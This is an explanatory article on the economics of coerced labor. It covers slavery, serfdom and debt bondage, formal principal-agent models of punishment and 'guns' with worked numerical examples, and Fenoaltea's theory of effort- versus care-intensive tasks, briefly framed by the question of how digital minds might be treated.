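# The economics of labor coercion and the productivity of punishment

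## What coerced labor is, and four ways of asking whether it pays

Coerced labor is work that people do, or whose terms they accept, because of force or the threat of force. Slavery is the best-known form; others include serfdom, prison camps and bonded debt. According to *The Economics of Labor Coercion* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2011), most labor transactions in human history were coerced. Slavery and forced labor dominated in ancient Greece, Egypt and Rome, and in Europe outside the cities, feudal obligations remained the main employment relationship until the nineteenth century. UN News (2022) put the number of people in forced labor in 2021 at 28 million, and Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, reported that private actors imposed 86 percent of it.

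Economists study coerced labor partly to find out when force extracts work at a profit and when it fails. Some now ask this about digital workers, which do not yet exist. A digital worker would be a mind run as software, such as an emulation (or "em"), which copies a particular human brain. The economists Robin Hanson and Bryan Caplan disagree about whether such workers would end up as slaves; Hanson argues his side in *The Future of Slavery*. If punishment makes people work, would an employer of digital minds profit from making them suffer? Nobody can observe an economy of emulations, so the evidence has to come from humans who have been forced, threatened, fined or frightened.

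### The forms of coerced labor

The International Labour Organization (ILO) defined forced labor in 1930 as work exacted "under the menace of any penalty" from a person who has not offered to do it voluntarily. An office worker who fears dismissal also works under the menace of a penalty, but is not a forced laborer under this definition because that worker chose the job and can leave it.

In chattel slavery one person owns another. The United Nations' 1956 *Supplementary Convention on the Abolition of Slavery* describes a slave as someone over whom another exercises "any or all of the powers attaching to the right of ownership". The owner can sell the slave separately from land and family. About 4 million people in the United States, 13 percent of the population, were enslaved on the eve of the Civil War, according to the count used in *One Giant Leap* (Hornbeck and Logan 2025).

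A serf must, by law, custom or agreement, live and work on someone else's estate and perform fixed services there, and cannot freely change that status. In the serfdom that Adam Smith described in the eighteenth century, serfs belonged to the land, so a lord could sell them with the estate but not separately.

Camp labor is work that a state forces its prisoners to do, as in the Soviet Gulag and the Nazi concentration camps. In debt bondage, a borrower pledges labor as security for a loan, and the lender does not count the labor's fair value toward repayment or sets no limit on how long the debtor must work. Under a penal contract, a worker may sign up freely, but quitting early is a crime. Britain's Master and Servant Acts put such contracts into law, and employers used them well into the nineteenth century.

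These arrangements differ in how much control they give over a person's life. Hanson separates control over someone's pain, control over their actions and control over their income, and a slaveholder may have all three. A creditor may want only the income and leave the debtor to choose a job and a home. Knowing that someone is a slave is therefore less help than one might expect in predicting how the owner will get the work done.

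### What it means for coercion to pay

Much of the argument over whether slavery "worked" comes from people who measure different things. Four measures are in use:

- The owner's profit is the value of the output minus what the owner pays for it.
- Output per worker divides the output by the number of workers, however long or hard they work.
- Total factor productivity divides output by all the inputs combined, including land, labor and capital.
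- Economic surplus is the value of output minus all costs, including those that the workers bear and nobody pays them for.

An invented farm shows how far apart these can drift. The figures are per field worker per year, in any currency.

| | Free labor | Coerced labor |
|---|---|---|
| Hours worked | 2,000 | 3,000 |
| Value of the crop | 100 | 120 |
| Land and tools | 30 | 30 |
| Wage, or food and shelter | 60 | 25 |
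| Overseers and guards | 0 | 15 |
| **Owner's profit** | **10** | **50** |
| Cost of the work to the worker | 60 | 110 |
| **Economic surplus** | **10** | **−35** |

The cost of the work to the worker is the smallest sum for which that person would choose to take the job and the life that goes with it. The free worker asks for 60 and gets 60. The coerced worker would ask for 110 because of the longer hours, the danger and the captivity, but gets 25 in food and shelter. The owner therefore gains 50 and the worker loses 85, a combined loss of 35 a year, even though output per worker has risen by a fifth.

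Total factor productivity for the same farm and harvest depends on how the accountant counts labor. If the accountant counts heads, values each worker at the free wage of 60 and leaves out the overseers, inputs stay at 90 while the crop rises from 100 to 120, so productivity rises by a fifth. If the accountant instead counts hours at the free hourly wage, the labor is worth 90. Adding 15 for overseers and 30 for land and tools brings inputs to 135, and productivity falls by a fifth.

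The size of the fall in surplus depends on the figure of 110, which no plantation ledger would contain, but surplus would also fall at considerably lower figures. If the coerced worker valued each hour as the free worker does and counted captivity itself as no loss, the cost would still be 90 and the surplus minus 15. Coercion would match the free farm only if the worker put the cost of 3,000 hours under guard at 65, barely more than that of 2,000 hours of free work. Hornbeck and Logan make the related point that slavery is not inefficient by definition. Had enslavers extracted enough value to outweigh the harm, slavery would have been largely a transfer from one group to another. They argue that it was instead inefficient theft, in which enslavers gained substantially less than the enslaved lost.

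"The owner's profit" can mean either the amount an owner extracts from a worker each year or the return on the worker's purchase price. If the worker on the invented farm could be expected to yield 50 a year indefinitely, and investors elsewhere earned 10 percent, a buyer would pay about 500 for that worker and earn an ordinary 10 percent on the purchase. The gain from coercion would go to whoever sold the worker, so a modest return on slaves is compatible with very heavy extraction.

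Estimates for the United States show a similar divergence between the measures. Allen, Chen and Naidu (2025), in *The Economic Geography of American Slavery*, built a model of the American economy of 1860 and then removed slavery from it. Slaveholders' profits vanished and farm output fell by 5.4 percent, yet GDP rose by 9.1 percent and the welfare of the formerly enslaved rose by roughly 1,200 percent. In Hornbeck and Logan's simpler model, total output instead falls after emancipation, but costs fall by considerably more, so the gains outweigh the losses in both calculations. Both are simulations or accounting exercises, and both have to assign a monetary value to the harm slavery did to the enslaved.

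### Adam Smith's claim and why economists reopened it

The oldest economic argument against slavery is about the owner's costs. Adam Smith, in *An Inquiry into the Nature and Causes of the Wealth of Nations* (1776), maintained that free labor is cheaper in the end, even in Boston, New York and Philadelphia, where wages were very high. One of his reasons concerns the "wear and tear" of workers, the cost of keeping them alive and raising their replacements, which every employer has to cover. Free workers receive that money as wages and spend it carefully, while a slaveholder leaves it to a careless overseer who wastes it.

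His better-known reason, in Book III of the same work, is about motive. A person who can own nothing has no interest except to eat as much and work as little as possible. Any work beyond what pays for the slave's keep must be "squeezed out of him by violence only", and so slave labor is "in the end the dearest of any".

Smith then had to explain why anyone owned slaves. He answered that people love to domineer and hate having to persuade their inferiors, so they will choose slaves wherever the law allows it and the crop earns enough to afford them. He thought sugar and tobacco did, and corn did not. In this view, slavery was a luxury that planters paid for with the profits from rich crops. But sugar planters could also have been rich partly because they used slaves. Smith offered no financial accounts that could show which explanation was right. He relied on Roman writers' complaints about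 slave-grown corn and on what he believed to be "the experience of all ages and nations".

Cliometricians, economists who apply economic theory and statistics to historical records, reopened the question in the mid-twentieth century. Alfred Conrad and John Meyer published the pioneering article in 1958, and Robert Fogel and Stanley Engerman the most disputed book in 1974. They challenged the view that the slave South was a stagnant society that kept slavery for social control and made little money from it. There was good reason to doubt this view. Enslavers had accumulated great wealth, crop yields were high, and several studies mentioned by Chicago Booth estimate that southern farm output fell by a third between 1860 and 1880, a period that includes abolition. If slave labor had been the most expensive kind, planters should have done better without it. But the fall in output alone is weak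 evidence, because the destruction of the Civil War also occurred in those years.

Smith and the cliometricians argued mainly about profit and output. Hornbeck and Logan call this the "business of slavery" and distinguish it from the economics of slavery, which would also count the costs to the enslaved. Showing that Smith was wrong about the planter's costs would therefore not settle whether slavery made the country richer.

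### Why a worker stays, and why a worker tries

An employer has to get a worker to take the job and then to put in the effort, and can use force to do either.

A worker will take a job only if it leaves them no worse off than refusing it would. Economists call this condition the participation constraint. What the worker would get by refusing is the outside option, or reservation utility. If a job is worth 10 to someone who could have 12 elsewhere, the employer can fill it by raising its value to 12 or by lowering the outside option to 10, for example by posting guards, confiscating identity papers, or getting courts to return runaways. Acemoglu and Wolitzky build their formal model of coercion on spending that lowers the outside option, which they call "guns" even when it buys no weapons.

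A worker who cannot leave can still dawdle, so getting effort from them is a separate problem. The incentive constraint is the condition that the worker prefers the level of effort the employer wants to any other. Whether it holds depends on how much better the consequences of good work are for the worker than those of bad work. If the worker would give 5 to avoid trying hard, a bonus worth 5 will bring about the effort. So will the threat of a beating that the worker would give 5 to avoid, or some mixture of the two. A pain incentive is a threat to inflict suffering when effort or output falls short.

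The two constraints affect each other. Free workers who expect beatings will demand higher pay or go elsewhere, so an employer cannot simply replace bonuses with beatings unless he has already made workers' outside options worse. Guards who stop workers from leaving therefore make it cheaper to discipline them, which is a large part of why coercion can be profitable for the employer.

Employers can gain money from a fine but not from inflicting pain, and the usual explanation for why they use pain anyway is limited liability. Here the term means that the worker has no wealth to take as a fine, so pay cannot fall below zero; it does not imply any legal protection. Once pay is at zero, an employer who wants a bigger penalty has to harm the worker physically, make the worker's living conditions worse or target the worker's family.

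Employers also may not know how much each worker can produce. In a mine, for example, a digger in soft rock might be able to fill ten carts a day and a digger in hard rock only five. If the owner cannot tell the rock apart, anyone in soft rock can claim to be in hard rock, deliver five carts and rest. If the owner pays something extra for each cart above five, the diggers in soft rock will fill all ten. Whatever they earn beyond what would compensate them for the extra effort is an information rent, a concession to workers who know something relevant that the employer cannot see. A brutal owner can try to avoid the concession by demanding ten carts from everyone and beating those who fall short. This may well get more carts out of the soft rock, but it also means beating the diggers in hard rock every day for something they cannot change.

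### A threat of pain and its infliction

If an overseer can see exactly how hard each person works, everyone knows this, and the penalty for slacking is severe enough, nobody will slack, so nobody will be punished. Acemoglu and Wolitzky note that in their model, as in standard models of this kind, punishment would never occur if employers could monitor perfectly. The "guns" in their model also serve as a threat, but the employer must actually pay for them, because workers would not be deterred by guards who weren't there.

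Punishment enters such models because employers can see results but must guess at effort. Suppose 1,000 field hands all work as hard as the overseer demands, but on any day illness, rain or a poor row leaves one in ten short of the quota. If each shortfall brings a beating, there are 100 beatings a day even though the threat has made everyone work. If better measurement cut the mistaken cases to one in a thousand, there would be one beating a day, with the same threat and the same effort. A worker's expected punishment is the chance of falling short multiplied by the severity of the penalty, so the amount of pain a system inflicts depends heavily on how often threats fail to induce effort or workers are punished despite making it.

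Threats also fail because people defy them, or because no one is strong enough to meet the quota. Some masters also punish more than profit requires, as we would expect from Smith's remark about the love of domineering. According to Hanson's summary of the historical literature, pain was "usually threatened, and often implemented" where owners took full control of their slaves.

The number of whippings on a plantation is a poor measure of how coercive it was, because a low count may mean either a lenient owner or workers too frightened to fall short. On the invented farm, the worker's cost of 110 could be just as high in a year without a single blow, because the long hours, the captivity and the fear would remain. Similarly, an employer who could read a digital worker's effort exactly might never need to inflict pain, but the worker would still spend its working life under the threat of it.

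## Formal models of pain and force as incentives

Economists who model coercion start from the participation and incentive constraints and add an employer who cares only about profit and can hurt people. They then work out which mix of pay, punishment and guards would cost the employer least. Their results describe what such an employer would do under the stated conditions, but economists need data to tell whether real employers behaved that way.

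### Why an employer would threaten pain

Chwe (1990), in *Why Were Workers Whipped?*, used a principal-agent model to show that threatening pain can be rational, and that the pain falls on people who are poor in the sense of having bad alternatives. Principal-agent models are the standard tool for cases where one party (the principal) wants effort from another (the agent) but sees only the results.

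Suppose that a worker who tries hard succeeds half the time, and will try hard only if success leaves them 10 units better off than failure. The employer can create this gap with a bonus for success, a beating for failure, or both. If beatings cost the employer nothing, the employer would prefer to use only beatings, but needs the worker to accept the job.

If the worker will take only a job worth at least 5 on average (before counting the effort), the employer has to pay 10 for success and cannot punish failure. If the worker would accept a job worth 0, the employer can pay 5 for success and inflict 5 for failure. A worker who would otherwise go hungry might accept a job worth −5, and then the employer pays nothing for success and inflicts 10 for failure. All three workers make the same effort, but those with worse alternatives are punished more harshly and paid less, with an average wage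 of 5 for the first, 2.5 for the second and nothing for the third.

These numbers are for a fixed level of effort. Chwe's model also lets effort change, and he still finds that workers with better outside options are better off whether they succeed or fail. Acemoglu and Wolitzky say this result depends on the worker being risk-averse, meaning the worker prefers a steady income to a gamble with the same average.

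Chwe uses the model to explain why employers beat child laborers but not adult ones during the industrial revolution. Blattman, who studies child soldiering, sees the same pattern in British factories and a Ugandan rebel army, where violence motivates people who have very bad options or are easy to control. Beber and Blattman use a related principal-agent model in *The Industrial Organization of Rebellion* and conclude that rebel leaders almost always do better by coercing children than by rewarding them. In the model, leaders recruit children by force when punishment and supervision take few resources and the children's outside options are poor.

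Chwe also writes that his model corrects a confusion in earlier models of slavery. He probably had in mind models like those that Ronald Findlay and, separately, Giorgio Canarella and John Tomaske published in 1975, since an earlier version of his paper, *Violence in Incentives*, cites both. As Acemoglu and Wolitzky describe them, these models treat slaves as "machines" whose output depends on payments and force. In such a model, a threatened beating is no different from an actual one, and the worker has nothing to decide. In a principal-agent model, force produces effort only by changing what the worker prefers to do, so an overseer who beat all the workers every evening, regardless of how much they had picked, would give them no reason to pick more.

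### When punishment costs the employer something

Real punishments usually cost something to carry out. A prison needs cells and warders, and a worker recovering from a whipping misses work. Xu Lee (2019), in *Costly Rewards and Punishments*, gives the principal, here the employer, one cost per unit of reward and another per unit of punishment. The total cost of each then depends on how often it is used. If both cost 1 per unit and workers succeed 80 times in 100, a reward of 10 for each success costs 800, while a punishment of 10 for each failure costs 200. If workers succeed only 20 times in 100, the rewards cost 200 and the punishments 800.

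Oddly, this means the worker can end up worse off when effort becomes more effective. Suppose effort lowers the worker's utility by 1, the chance of success without effort is one fifth, and the worker's outside option gives a utility of −1.5.

- If effort raises the chance of success to 0.4, rewards are cheaper than punishments. The employer offers a reward of 5, and the worker comes out at 1.
- If effort raises the chance to 0.6, punishments are cheaper. The employer would use nothing else if the worker would stand for it, but has to combine a punishment of 2 with a reward of 0.5. The worker gets −1.5, the same as from refusing.
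- If effort raises the chance to 0.9, a punishment of about 1.4 is enough by itself. The worker suffers it only one time in ten and gets about −1.1.

The numbers are invented, but Xu Lee proves the general pattern. She suggests this pattern may help explain why feudal societies punished unskilled labor while capitalist ones reward productive labor.

Workers may also doubt that a threatened punishment will happen, because punishing a worker who has already failed is costly and gains the employer nothing. Xu Lee finds that an employer who cannot make binding commitments, but deals with the same worker repeatedly, can credibly offer only a limited total of reward and punishment. Very harsh threats are not believable because carrying them out would cost the employer too much, and a larger promised reward makes any given threat less believable.

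### Adding guns to the model

The employer in Chwe's model takes the worker's outside option as given. This assumption fits a factory owner who hires the children of poor families, but a slaveholder also buys guns or anything else that makes that option worse. Acemoglu and Wolitzky point out that Chwe defined forcing someone to work as changing what that person would get by refusing, but left such changes out of his model. Their main innovation is to include them.

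In their model, an employer and a worker are matched, as a serf born on an estate is matched with its lord. The worker has no wealth. The employer has a project worth v if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. The employer first buys guns g at a cost k(g), where each extra gun costs more than the last, and at the same time commits to the pay and punishment for each outcome. The worker then accepts or refuses. A worker who refuses gets u − g, where u is the ordinary outside option. A worker who accepts chooses an effort a between 0 and 1, which is also the project's chance of success. Effort brings the worker disutility c(a), which rises ever more steeply.

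The employer pays the worker w after success and inflicts a punishment p after failure, because paying and punishing for the same outcome would waste money, and rewarding failure or punishing success would weaken the incentive. In the basic version of the model, inflicting p costs the employer nothing.

The worker's expected utility is aw − (1−a)p − c(a). Raising effort a little shifts some probability from failure to success, which is worth w + p to the worker. The worker keeps raising effort until the extra cost of trying, written c′(a), equals that gain:

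w + p = c′(a)

This is the incentive constraint. The employer also pushes the worker down to the point where accepting is only just as good as refusing, which gives the participation constraint:

aw − (1−a)p − c(a) = u − g

Replacing p in the second equation with c′(a) − w and rearranging gives the pay after success:

w = (1−a)c′(a) + c(a) + u − g

The punishment after failure is whatever remains of the gap:

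p = ac′(a) − c(a) − u + g

One more unit of guns lets the employer cut the payment and raise the punishment by one unit each. The gap between them stays the same, and so does the worker's effort.

The employer's profit is a(v − w) − k(g). An extra unit of guns saves one unit of pay each time the worker succeeds and saves nothing when the worker fails, since failure earns no pay anyway. The average saving is therefore a, and the employer buys guns until the next unit would cost exactly that much:

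k′(g) = a

Most of the results follow from this equation. An employer who wants more effort will have to pay for success more often, so guns that lower the payment are worth more to them. An employer who already has guns pays less for each success, so more effort is worth inducing. Force and effort are therefore complements in this model, meaning that having more of one raises the value of the other.

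Guns and pain also depend on each other. If an employer could only withhold pay, the bonus needed to induce effort might leave the worker well above the outside option, and spending money on guns to lower that option would then be a waste. The employer needs punishments to bring the worker down to the lower outside option.

### A worked example

The following numbers are illustrative and do not describe an actual plantation. Let the cost of effort be c(a) = −a − ln(1−a), which starts at zero and rises without limit as the probability of success, a, approaches one. Let guns cost 0.97g²/2, the outside option u be 0.1, and a success be worth 1.28.

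With this cost of effort, c′(a) is a/(1−a), and the formula for pay simplifies to w = −ln(1−a) + 0.1 − g. If the employer cannot buy guns, profit is a × (1.18 + ln(1−a)), which is highest when effort is 0.40. If guns are available, the employer buys g = a/0.97, and the most profitable effort is 0.50.

| | Without guns | With guns |
|---|---|---|
| Guns | 0 | 0.52 |
| Effort, or chance of success | 0.40 | 0.50 |
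| Pay after success | 0.61 | 0.28 |
| Punishment after failure | 0.06 | 0.72 |
| Cost of the guns | 0 | 0.13 |
| **Employer's profit** | **0.27** | **0.37** |
| **Worker's utility** | **0.10** | **−0.42** |
| **Both together** | **0.37** | **−0.04** |

Even the worker who faces no guns accepts a small punishment. To get an effort of 0.40 from pay alone, the employer would have to pay 0.67 for a success, which would leave the worker with 0.16. The worker needs only 0.10, so the employer takes back the difference by lowering the pay slightly and adding a mild penalty.

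With guns, effort and output both rise by a quarter, but profit rises by nearly two fifths because the employer pays less than half as much for each success. The worker tries harder because failure is much worse, and ends up worse off by 0.52, equal to the quantity of guns.

Together the two lose 0.41. The additional effort creates some value, since it adds 0.13 to expected output and the exertion lowers the worker's welfare by about 0.08. But average punishment rises from 0.03 to 0.36 and the guns cost a further 0.13, and neither the pain nor the guns produce anything directly.

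### Is coercion ever efficient?

Acemoglu and Wolitzky prove that guns always lower the combined welfare of employer and worker in their model. Each unit of guns lowers the worker's utility by one unit. The employer recovers only a fraction *a* of that loss, where *a* is the probability of success, because the saving comes only after a success, and the employer also has to buy the guns. Fogel and Engerman argued in their disputed book that slaves in the American South were highly productive and that the system may have been economically efficient. Coercion does raise effort in the model, but it still lowers combined welfare, so high productivity among the enslaved would not show that slavery was efficient.

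Effort itself can become excessive. In the worked example, if the employer could see effort and the worker could pay fines, the effort that maximizes the value of the crop minus the burden on the worker would be 0.56, still above the 0.50 under coercion. But if the 0.97 in the cost of guns fell below about 0.6, the employer would push effort past 0.56, and the last bit of effort would burden the worker by more than the value of the crop it added.

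In Chwe's model, by contrast, coercion usually increases efficiency, according to Acemoglu and Wolitzky. The worker always gets at least the value of a fixed outside option, so the power to punish can only widen the range of contracts the two sides might agree on. For example, someone with no savings might accept a job with a penalty for failure because the employer would not offer the job without the power to impose it. Chwe's model is the better guide when the worker's alternatives are bad because of poverty and the employer merely benefits from this, while Acemoglu and Wolitzky's is better when the employer has used guards to make those alternatives bad.

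Acemoglu and Wolitzky find that guns still lower combined welfare when workers can run away after a failure to avoid the punishment, as long as the employer cannot hurt a worker who flees late more than one who refuses at the start. This is the one case in which guns might have helped both sides. If workers could escape punishment, no threat would be believable, and a worker might be glad in advance of a fence that made running impossible.

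### Better alternatives, richer employers and training

In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, an employer responds to a better outside option by buying fewer guns, rather than more to cancel it out. Workers with better alternatives are more expensive to reward, so the employer settles for less effort from them. They then succeed less often, which makes guns less valuable because guns save money only after a success. In the worked example, when the outside option, u, rises from 0.1 to 0.3, guns fall from 0.52 to 0.47. The worker's utility rises by about 0.25, more than the 0.2 improvement in the outside option.

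The drop in guns is only about a tenth, though. The direction of the effect follows from the model's assumptions, but its size depends on how strongly effort responds. An effect this small might be hard to detect in historical records.

Greater demand for what the worker produces has the opposite effect. If a success becomes worth 1.48 instead of 1.28, guns rise to 0.55 and the worker's utility falls from −0.42 to −0.45. In free labor markets, workers usually benefit when their employer becomes more productive because they share in the gain, but in this model coerced workers are better off with a less productive master. The payment for success rises from 0.28 to 0.32 even as the worker's utility falls, so pay is a poor guide to welfare. Fogel and Engerman observed that heavily coerced workers were not necessarily paid less, and the model accounts for this without assuming that slavery was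 efficient.

The same reasoning applies to the slave trade. The employers who can get the most output from a worker will pay the most for one, and they also use the most force. Acemoglu and Wolitzky find that a market in slaves therefore makes the enslaved worse off on average, even if it brings no new people into slavery and the price of the crop stays the same. It can also lower the combined welfare of owners and slaves, although it moves workers to where they produce most.

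Coercion also changes what workers want to learn. If a skill would raise the value of a worker's output to the current employer by 0.2 but be useless anywhere else, the worker should refuse to learn it even for free, because the employer would respond with more coercion. A skill that raised the outside option by 0.2 would be worth about 0.25 to the worker, so coerced workers have an unusually strong reason to learn things that would help them elsewhere. Employers, by contrast, will invest in whatever raises output on the estate by more than it raises workers' outside options.

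This makes coercion less viable in work that needs skills specific to one employer that workers acquire on their own initiative. Acemoglu and Wolitzky offer this as one reason why force is rarer in work that depends on care. The explanation applies only where work that depends on care also needs such skills. That may be true of a craftsman in a workshop, but a nursemaid's care has little to do with skills that only one household can use.

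### Domar and the neo-Malthusians on labor scarcity

Historians and economists have long disagreed about whether a shortage of workers leads to more coercion or less. The economist Evsey Domar argued in 1970 that it leads to more. When labor is scarce, free workers can demand high wages, so landowners have more to gain by keeping workers by force. This fits the Caribbean, where Europeans introduced slavery on islands whose populations had collapsed early in colonization.

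The neo-Malthusians, historians who explain economic change by the rise and fall of population, hold that labor scarcity reduces coercion. In their account, the Black Death and later population losses gave the surviving serfs of Western Europe better opportunities, especially in towns, and weakened lords' control over them. Robert Brenner objected in 1976 that population also fell in Eastern Europe, but lords there tightened serfdom, in what historians call the second serfdom.

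Acemoglu and Wolitzky accommodate both theories by separating two effects of a labor shortage. Fewer workers produce less grain, so its price rises and each success is worth more to the employer. This labor demand effect encourages coercion, as Domar's thesis requires. The shortage also leads employers of free labor elsewhere to pay more, which improves the workers' outside option. This outside option effect discourages coercion, as the neo-Malthusians would expect. In the model, v and u influence the choice of effort and guns only through their difference, so the effect of a shortage on coercion depends on which of the two rises more.

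The worked example shows this if a labor shortage adds 0.2 to one or the other, or to both.

| What the shortage raises | Value of a success | Outside option | Guns | Worker's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (starting point) | 1.28 | 0.10 | 0.52 | −0.42 |
| Only the price of output | 1.48 | 0.10 | 0.55 | −0.45 |
| Only the outside option | 1.28 | 0.30 | 0.47 | −0.17 |
| Both equally | 1.48 | 0.30 | 0.52 | −0.22 |

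Acemoglu and Wolitzky suggest that in Western Europe after the plague, towns and vacant land may have improved serfs' outside option by more than grain prices rose. In Eastern Europe, the population fell while Western demand for Eastern grain was strong, and the region had only a few weak towns for serfs to run to. The effect of grain prices would then have outweighed that of the outside option, and lords would have coerced more.

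This is a plausible reading of the two cases, but the model could explain either outcome. Testing it requires measuring both the price of output and the workers' alternatives. Acemoglu and Wolitzky offer no such measurements for the Black Death or the second serfdom, though they mention evidence from Britain's Master and Servant Acts that is consistent with the labor demand effect.

Acemoglu and Wolitzky show that labor scarcity also discourages coercion if employers must build forts and hire guards before they know whether they will find anyone to coerce. In a shortage, some of those guards have nobody to watch. This effect holds even if neither prices nor outside options change.

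Employers also affect one another. A runaway may escape to freedom but may also be caught by another coercive employer, and the more likely this is, the less a worker gains by running. If the chance is one half, every unit of guns that the other employers use lowers the worker's outside option by one unit, even before the worker's own employer buys any. That makes coercion more profitable for this employer too, so the practice can sustain itself across a region. Blattman writes that slavery and serfdom work best when the overlords control the legal system or can hunt runaways down. In the basic model each employer buys guns alone, whereas real planters got much of their coercive power from sheriffs and judges at public expense.

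### Resentment, sabotage and damaged workers

Workers in these models respond to a beating as they would to losing a bonus of equal value, because their effort depends only on the gap w + p, not on how much of it is pain. They feel no resentment at threats and no loyalty in return for decent treatment. A worker who took satisfaction in the employer's failures would need a larger gap to make the same effort, and if harsher punishment increased that satisfaction, each new threat would partly cancel its own effect. Xu Lee comes closest to this in remarking that resistance to a punishment depends on what people expected. Workers used to bad conditions may not protest at having to share an office, while those used to good conditions may resent losing free smoothies.

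Acemoglu and Wolitzky treat sabotage only partially. They note that coerced workers have a reason to damage the employer's productive assets, since a more productive estate leads the employer to use more guns and the damage makes coercion less profitable. Their model does not include sabotage out of revenge, and workers in it can fail to produce output but cannot also destroy property. Chwe's own paper discusses the dangers of this kind of rational-choice modeling.

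The models also assume that pain doesn't impair the worker's abilities. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, the cost of effort c(a) and the value of a success v are the same whether the worker is fed and rested or injured and terrified. The game lasts only one round, so the employer never has to rely on a worker who is still injured or tired from the day before.

In the worked example, guns raise the employer's profit from 0.27 to 0.37 if a success is worth 1.28 with or without them. If living under the guns lowered the quality of the work so that a success was worth only 1.06, about a sixth less, profit would fall back to 0.27 and the employer would gain nothing from using force.

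## Why force suits some tasks and not others

Fear probably lowers the quality of some kinds of work more than others. A frightened man may well shovel faster, but he may also prune a vine badly. Fenoaltea (1984) built a theory of slavery on this difference in *Slavery and Supervision in Comparative Perspective*. He holds that pain gets more effort out of people than ordinary rewards do, but less care. One reason is anxiety, which spoils careful work more than heavy work. Another is ill will, because a resentful worker who tends an owner's animals or trees can do damage that nobody notices for months.

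### Effort and care

Output in an effort-intensive task depends mainly on how hard people work, which an overseer can see, while output in a care-intensive task depends on attention, judgment and goodwill, which an overseer sees poorly. Most jobs need both effort and care, so Fenoaltea defines the difference by how easily one can replace the other, much as economists distinguish labor-intensive from capital-intensive industries. Hauling ore out of a mine is effort-intensive, for example, because carrying it carefully hardly makes up for carrying half as much.

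As an invented example, suppose that output equals effort to the power s times care to the power 1 − s, where s is the weight of effort in the task. Suppose also that replacing rewards with threats of pain raises effort by 30 percent and lowers care by 30 percent. Output then rises by 15 percent if s is 0.8, but falls by 5 percent if s is 0.5 and by 21 percent if s is 0.2. The threats raise output only if s is above about 0.58, and an owner would also have to compare the cost of the rewards with the cost of the overseers.

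Supervision is cheap when a task depends mainly on effort, because one overseer at the edge of a field can see which of thirty workers has fallen behind. To check whether thirty people are pruning vines well, the same overseer would have to inspect every cut and know as much about vines as the workers do. Workers who fear punishment also have a reason to hide their mistakes.

The chance of freedom follows from the same reasoning. An owner who relies on the whip has little to gain by promising to free anyone, and would lose a worker by doing it. An owner who needs goodwill can offer manumission, the legal freeing of an enslaved person, as the largest reward available. Fenoaltea's premises therefore lead to these predictions:

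| Work | Mostly needs | Punishment | Supervision | Chance of freedom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unskilled mining | Effort | Harsh | Close | Very low |
| Rowing galleys | Effort | Harsh | Close | Very low |
| Cotton and sugar | Effort | Harsh | Close | Low |
| Vines and olives | Care | Mild | Loose | Higher |
| Crafts | Care | Mild | Loose | High |
| Household service | Care | Mild | Loose | High |

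### Mines and galleys

Roman mines fit well, since ancient writers such as Diodorus and Strabo described terrible hardship among their workers. Fenoaltea offers a sharper comparison from Potosí, the silver mine in colonial Bolivia, where unfree workers carried and ground the ore while the skilled pick-men who cut it from the seam were all free. Because both groups worked in the same mine, differences in law or culture between countries cannot explain this division of work. But the unpleasantness of some jobs might explain it, since Fenoaltea himself lists ore-grinding at Potosí among those so disagreeable that they seem to have been left to unfree workers.

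Enslaved miners in the Chocó region of Colombia won their freedom unusually often. Fenoaltea explains this apparent counterexample by arguing that they worked in placer mines, where separating gold from loose gravel takes more care than effort. This is plausible, since a careless or angry worker can let gold wash away, and a dishonest one can pocket it.

Galleys are a weaker example of work suited to force than the familiar picture of the galley slave suggests. Conditions were harsh, and Fenoaltea remarks that a convict who survived his term at the oar was fortunate. But the best arrangement of oars needed skilled rowers. The choice between free and enslaved crews also depended on whether the fleet was permanent, how long the campaigning season lasted and whether the rowers had to fight.

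### Cotton fields and vineyards

Both the American South and Roman Italy had large farms worked by slaves, but they grew different crops. Fenoaltea compares how much property a careless or vengeful worker could ruin in each place. In 1860 an enslaved person in the South worked with about $600 of assets, mostly land. He estimates that about $200 of this, mainly livestock, equipment and buildings, depended on careful handling. That was a quarter of the price of an average slave and an eighth of the price of a prime field hand.

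For Roman vineyards he uses figures that go back to Columella, a Roman writer on farming. Establishing a vineyard cost some 2,000 sesterces per *iugerum* (about a quarter of a hectare). An ordinary slave cost about the same and could tend five *iugera*, so the plantings in his care were worth about five times his price. Even if each worker had four dependents who each cost as much as he did, the plantings would have been worth as much as all five people. Some of this money went into improvements that nobody could undo, but the figure also omits the estate's buildings, tools and animals.

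Columella's advice on managing workers mostly matches what Fenoaltea would expect. Columella disapproved of farming with chain gangs and wanted an overseer who could control people without cruelty. He even recommended keeping slaves in the infirmary when they were only pretending to be ill. Fenoaltea suggests that an estate might have profited from hiring an outside gang that could be driven with pain to do heavy digging, because treating its own slaves that way would have lost it their goodwill later.

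Lumber and turpentine were at the other extreme. Slave labor seems to have been very profitable in Southern lumbering, and after abolition, turpentine farms were the last employers outside prisons to drive workers with pain.

The evidence on how often owners freed slaves is harder to interpret. American owners freed about 0.06 percent of slaves a year in the 1850s. An old estimate from Roman tax receipts implies that Romans freed 16,000 slaves a year between 81 and 49 BC, or roughly 0.4 to 0.5 percent of a slave population of 3 to 4 million. But the historian P. A. Brunt dismissed such calculations as worthless, and Fenoaltea thinks Brunt was probably right. He puts more trust in literary evidence, such as Cicero's reference to six years as the normal term of captivity.

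Fenoaltea also uses Diocletian's edict on prices, which valued a male slave between 40 and 60 at 80 percent of one between 16 and 40. Buyers who paid that much for older men were probably not paying for strength or long service. He concedes that high mortality among the younger men would have had the same effect on prices.

Even if Roman owners did free far more people, crops may not be the reason. Temin (2001), in *The Labor Supply of the Early Roman Empire*, also holds that frequent manumission gave Roman slaves a reason to cooperate, but he treats this frequency as a difference between Roman slavery and slavery in the Americas as a whole. Comparisons within one society would be better evidence. Fenoaltea cites the sociologist Orlando Patterson, who found higher manumission rates in towns in societies as different as ancient Rome, Han China and the Caribbean. Town slaves more often did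 crafts and services, as the theory requires, but they also had more chances to earn money to buy their freedom.

Slaves on American plantations were so rarely allowed to buy their freedom that the economist John Moes could name only two planters who permitted it. Fenoaltea traced both cases to one man, John McDonogh, whose slaves made bricks and built houses.

### Crafts, households and early factories

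Owners of ironworks in Maryland and Virginia seem to have preferred incentive payments to the whip, while mine owners in the same states did not. The contrast is good evidence for Fenoaltea because the law and the period were the same. Roman owners freed household servants as a reward for loyal service, often on condition that they kept working. These servants had little opportunity to earn enough to buy their freedom, so the owner had to grant it without payment.

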